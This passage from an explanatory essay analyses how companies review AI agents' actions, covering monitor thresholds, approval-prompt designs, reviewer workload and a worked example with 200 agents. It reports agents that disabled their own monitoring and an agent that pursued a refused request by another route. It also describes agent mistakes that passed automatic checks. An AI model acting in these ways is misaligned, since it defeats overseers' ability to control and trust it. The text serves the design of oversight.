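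For actions that are easy to reverse, the desk can keep a log and read a sample later. Some monitors also work after the fact. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that its monitor reviews actions while the agent carries on working. The monitor can stop the session, but that doesn't undo any action that has already finished. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

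The threshold for escalating a case instead of logging it could also change with the reviewers' workload. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for a submarine's cyber-defence display. The system would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby. It would then log the case, show the operator its riskiest step, request a full review or send it to specialists on shore.

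The display could stop showing alerts just when an intrusion would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the vessel's exposure to attack separately and lower the threshold when exposure is high. They also require operators to review some cases that the system would otherwise handle alone. Nobody has tested the design, but a software company could try a simpler version based on the length of the review queue.

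### Reviewing plans, single actions or the whole history

Approving a plan replaces dozens of decisions with one, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But a plan can't cover what the agent runs into later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

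A single action can also mislead when it is viewed alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

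They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, with half of the requests unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
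| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it around the consequence could be due to chance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most approval prompts in commercial products still show only a raw command on a single line.

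Prompts with more information take longer to review. A person could answer about 220 short prompts an hour and stop 45% of the unsafe actions, or answer about 110 of the fullest prompts and stop 76%. If the queue never ran out, a reviewer would stop about a fifth more unsafe actions per hour with the short prompts. The fuller prompts are therefore better only if the monitor has already cut the queue to a length that reviewers have time for.

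### A worked example with 200 agents

Suppose a company has 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, or 100,000 in total, and 50 of those actions would do harm. Fixed rules block 200 actions, 10 of them harmful. A monitor scores the other 99,800, which include 40 harmful ones. At a high threshold, it flags 28 of the 40 and 0.1% of the legitimate actions, or 128 cases in all. Lowering the threshold raises the number of harmful actions flagged to 36, but also raises the share of legitimate actions flagged to 1%, which brings the total to 1,034 cases.

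Suppose two reviewers have ten hours a day between them. At three minutes per case, they can review 200 cases, and they stop 80% of the harmful ones. With 1,034 cases, they have 35 seconds for each and stop only 20%. All these rates are invented, but 80% is close to the best result in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 20% is slightly better than Anthropic's testers managed. For simplicity, the example assumes that the reviewers never reject a legitimate action.

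| Arrangement | Cases for people | Harmful actions stopped (of 50) | Legitimate actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, low threshold | 1,034 | 17 | 190 |
| People decide, high threshold | 128 | 32 | 190 |
| Monitor blocks, high threshold | 0 | 38 | 290 |
| Monitor blocks, low threshold | 0 | 46 | 1,188 |
| Monitor blocks at high threshold, people review 200 cases from just below it | 200 | 39 | 290 |

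The table's totals include the 10 harmful actions that fixed rules block. The number of harmful actions that people stop falls from about 22 to 7 when they are sent more cases, as in Turan's model. The company would stop more harm if nobody reviewed the flagged cases. The only change reviewers can make to a flagged action is to release it, so wrong releases add harm and correct ones save legitimate work. Here the reviewers release 100 legitimate actions a day and let through about six harmful ones. Their review is worthwhile only if letting one harmful action through is less bad than wrongly blocking about 18 legitimate ones.

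The best threshold also depends on the type of action. If the monitor blocks actions without review, moving from the high threshold to the low one stops 8 more harmful actions and 898 more legitimate ones, or about 112 legitimate actions for each harmful one. A company might accept 112 interruptions to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but not to prevent a badly named file.

People can stop harmful actions that the monitor missed only by reviewing actions it allowed. The 906 cases between the two thresholds include 8 harmful ones, so reviewing 200 of them a day stops one or two. Below the low threshold, only about one action in 25,000 is harmful, so someone who reviewed 100 a day would find a harmful one about every eight months. Randomly sampling these actions helps find unexpected kinds of behaviour, but it directly prevents very little harm.

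### How reviewers find out whether they were right

A reviewer who approves a harmful action may never learn that it was harmful. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made the automatic checks fail. When the checks passed, participants often missed the mistake and remained highly confident. Some inspected the work but ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for telling them whether the actions they approved turned out to be harmful.

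Planted cases give the quickest feedback, as test alarms do on a gearbox desk. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add a comparison that uses real past cases. A desk can first give reviewers plenty of time to establish the right answers, then measure how many of the same cases reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference shows how many cases they miss because of the workload.

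Reviewers should also learn what an agent did after they rejected its request. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit.

Detailed records of approval times and missed test cases can show when reviewers at a desk are becoming less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such records but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge staff. Reviewers who expect to be judged on them may start rejecting borderline actions to protect their scores.

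### Where the comparison with machines holds

Agent actions are much easier to check than gearbox alarms. In the earlier example, checking 59 dismissed gearbox alarms cost €118,000 and required crews to visit turbines. Checking 59 agent actions at three minutes each takes about three hours. A desk can therefore measure its monitor's precision every week and find out within days whether a new threshold works. Reviewers may still mislabel actions when the harm is subtle, as the missed programming mistakes show.

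A company can also pause an agent immediately and rerun its past work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a whole session, not just the latest action, and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the agent had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. However, a replayed agent may act differently because its outputs are partly random and the original environment is hard to rebuild exactly. Replaying each session several times would give a more reliable result.

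### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a gearbox, an agent might react to the model that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Missing data from a turbine usually means a broken sensor, but when data from an agent is missing, operators should stop the agent until someone has checked.

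Agents can also adapt to their reviewers through training. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train later models on it. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour those summaries, which makes careful review harder. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not a measured effect.

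Another difference is that agents can share a model. Most gearboxes wear out one at a time, but 200 agents built on one model may all misread the same instruction on the same morning. In the worked example, an average of 40 harmful actions a day reached the monitor. If they all came from one misunderstanding a month, 1,200 would arrive on a single day and none on the rest. Even at the high threshold, reviewers would face about 940 cases that day, nearly five times what they can handle. Comparing each agent with its neighbours wouldn't help, because they would all be making the same mistake.

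Reid and colleagues warn that a language model judging an agent's work can make the same errors as the agent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the work is correct. Using a different model as the monitor should help, though two models trained on similar data may still miss the same errors. One advantage of agents sharing a fault is that a single correction can fix it in all of them.

Finally, people can disagree about what counts as a fault. An inspector who opens a gearbox can usually see whether the bearing is worn, but whether an agent should install a software package without asking depends on how much risk the company accepts. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1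 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less. A desk needs written rules with examples before it can measure precision. Otherwise its figures will depend on who labelled the actions.

### What should be left to people

OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell automated monitors, still advise having people review the most consequential actions. A person may know what the user meant, and a company can hold that person responsible for the decision. Most evidence against approval prompts comes from people who face a stream of routine requests, so it doesn't show that people would approve one well-explained request a day without checking it. But even with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Human approval is therefore worth keeping for a short list of irreversible actions, in addition to the monitor's check,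 but it shouldn't overrule the monitor.

For everything else, the strongest evidence supports letting the monitor decide and having people audit it. In Anthropic's study, auto mode stopped 89% of the planted commands, regardless of session length. It did much worse on vaguely worded tasks, and an audit can't reverse harm that has already happened. Audits may also get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who stop doing the work lose the skill to judge it.

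Reid and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen, whereas a search engine returns results for the user to judge. They agree that better tools would help but doubt that tools alone can prevent fatigue. Some of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the loss of skill among people who review agents is likely but unmeasured. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, which would keep reviewers in practice and give the company human judgements to compare with the monitor's.

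A more restrictive view is that companies should run only as many agents as their staff can supervise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists in name only once output persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, which is likely when output is easy to increase but adding reviewers takes time. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When cases exceeded it, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

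The number of agents people can supervise depends mostly on what they review. In the worked example, two reviewers can handle 200 cases a day. If they had to answer every permission prompt, and 7.2% of actions caused one, as in OpenAI's snapshot of its own agents, they could supervise five agents. With a monitor, they could supervise 38 at the low threshold and 312 at the high threshold.

A limit prevents the backlog that would make approvals and audits meaningless, though it won't make reviewers attentive. The company should set the limit in cases per reviewer, because a limit on the number of agents would stop matching the workload as soon as someone changed the threshold.
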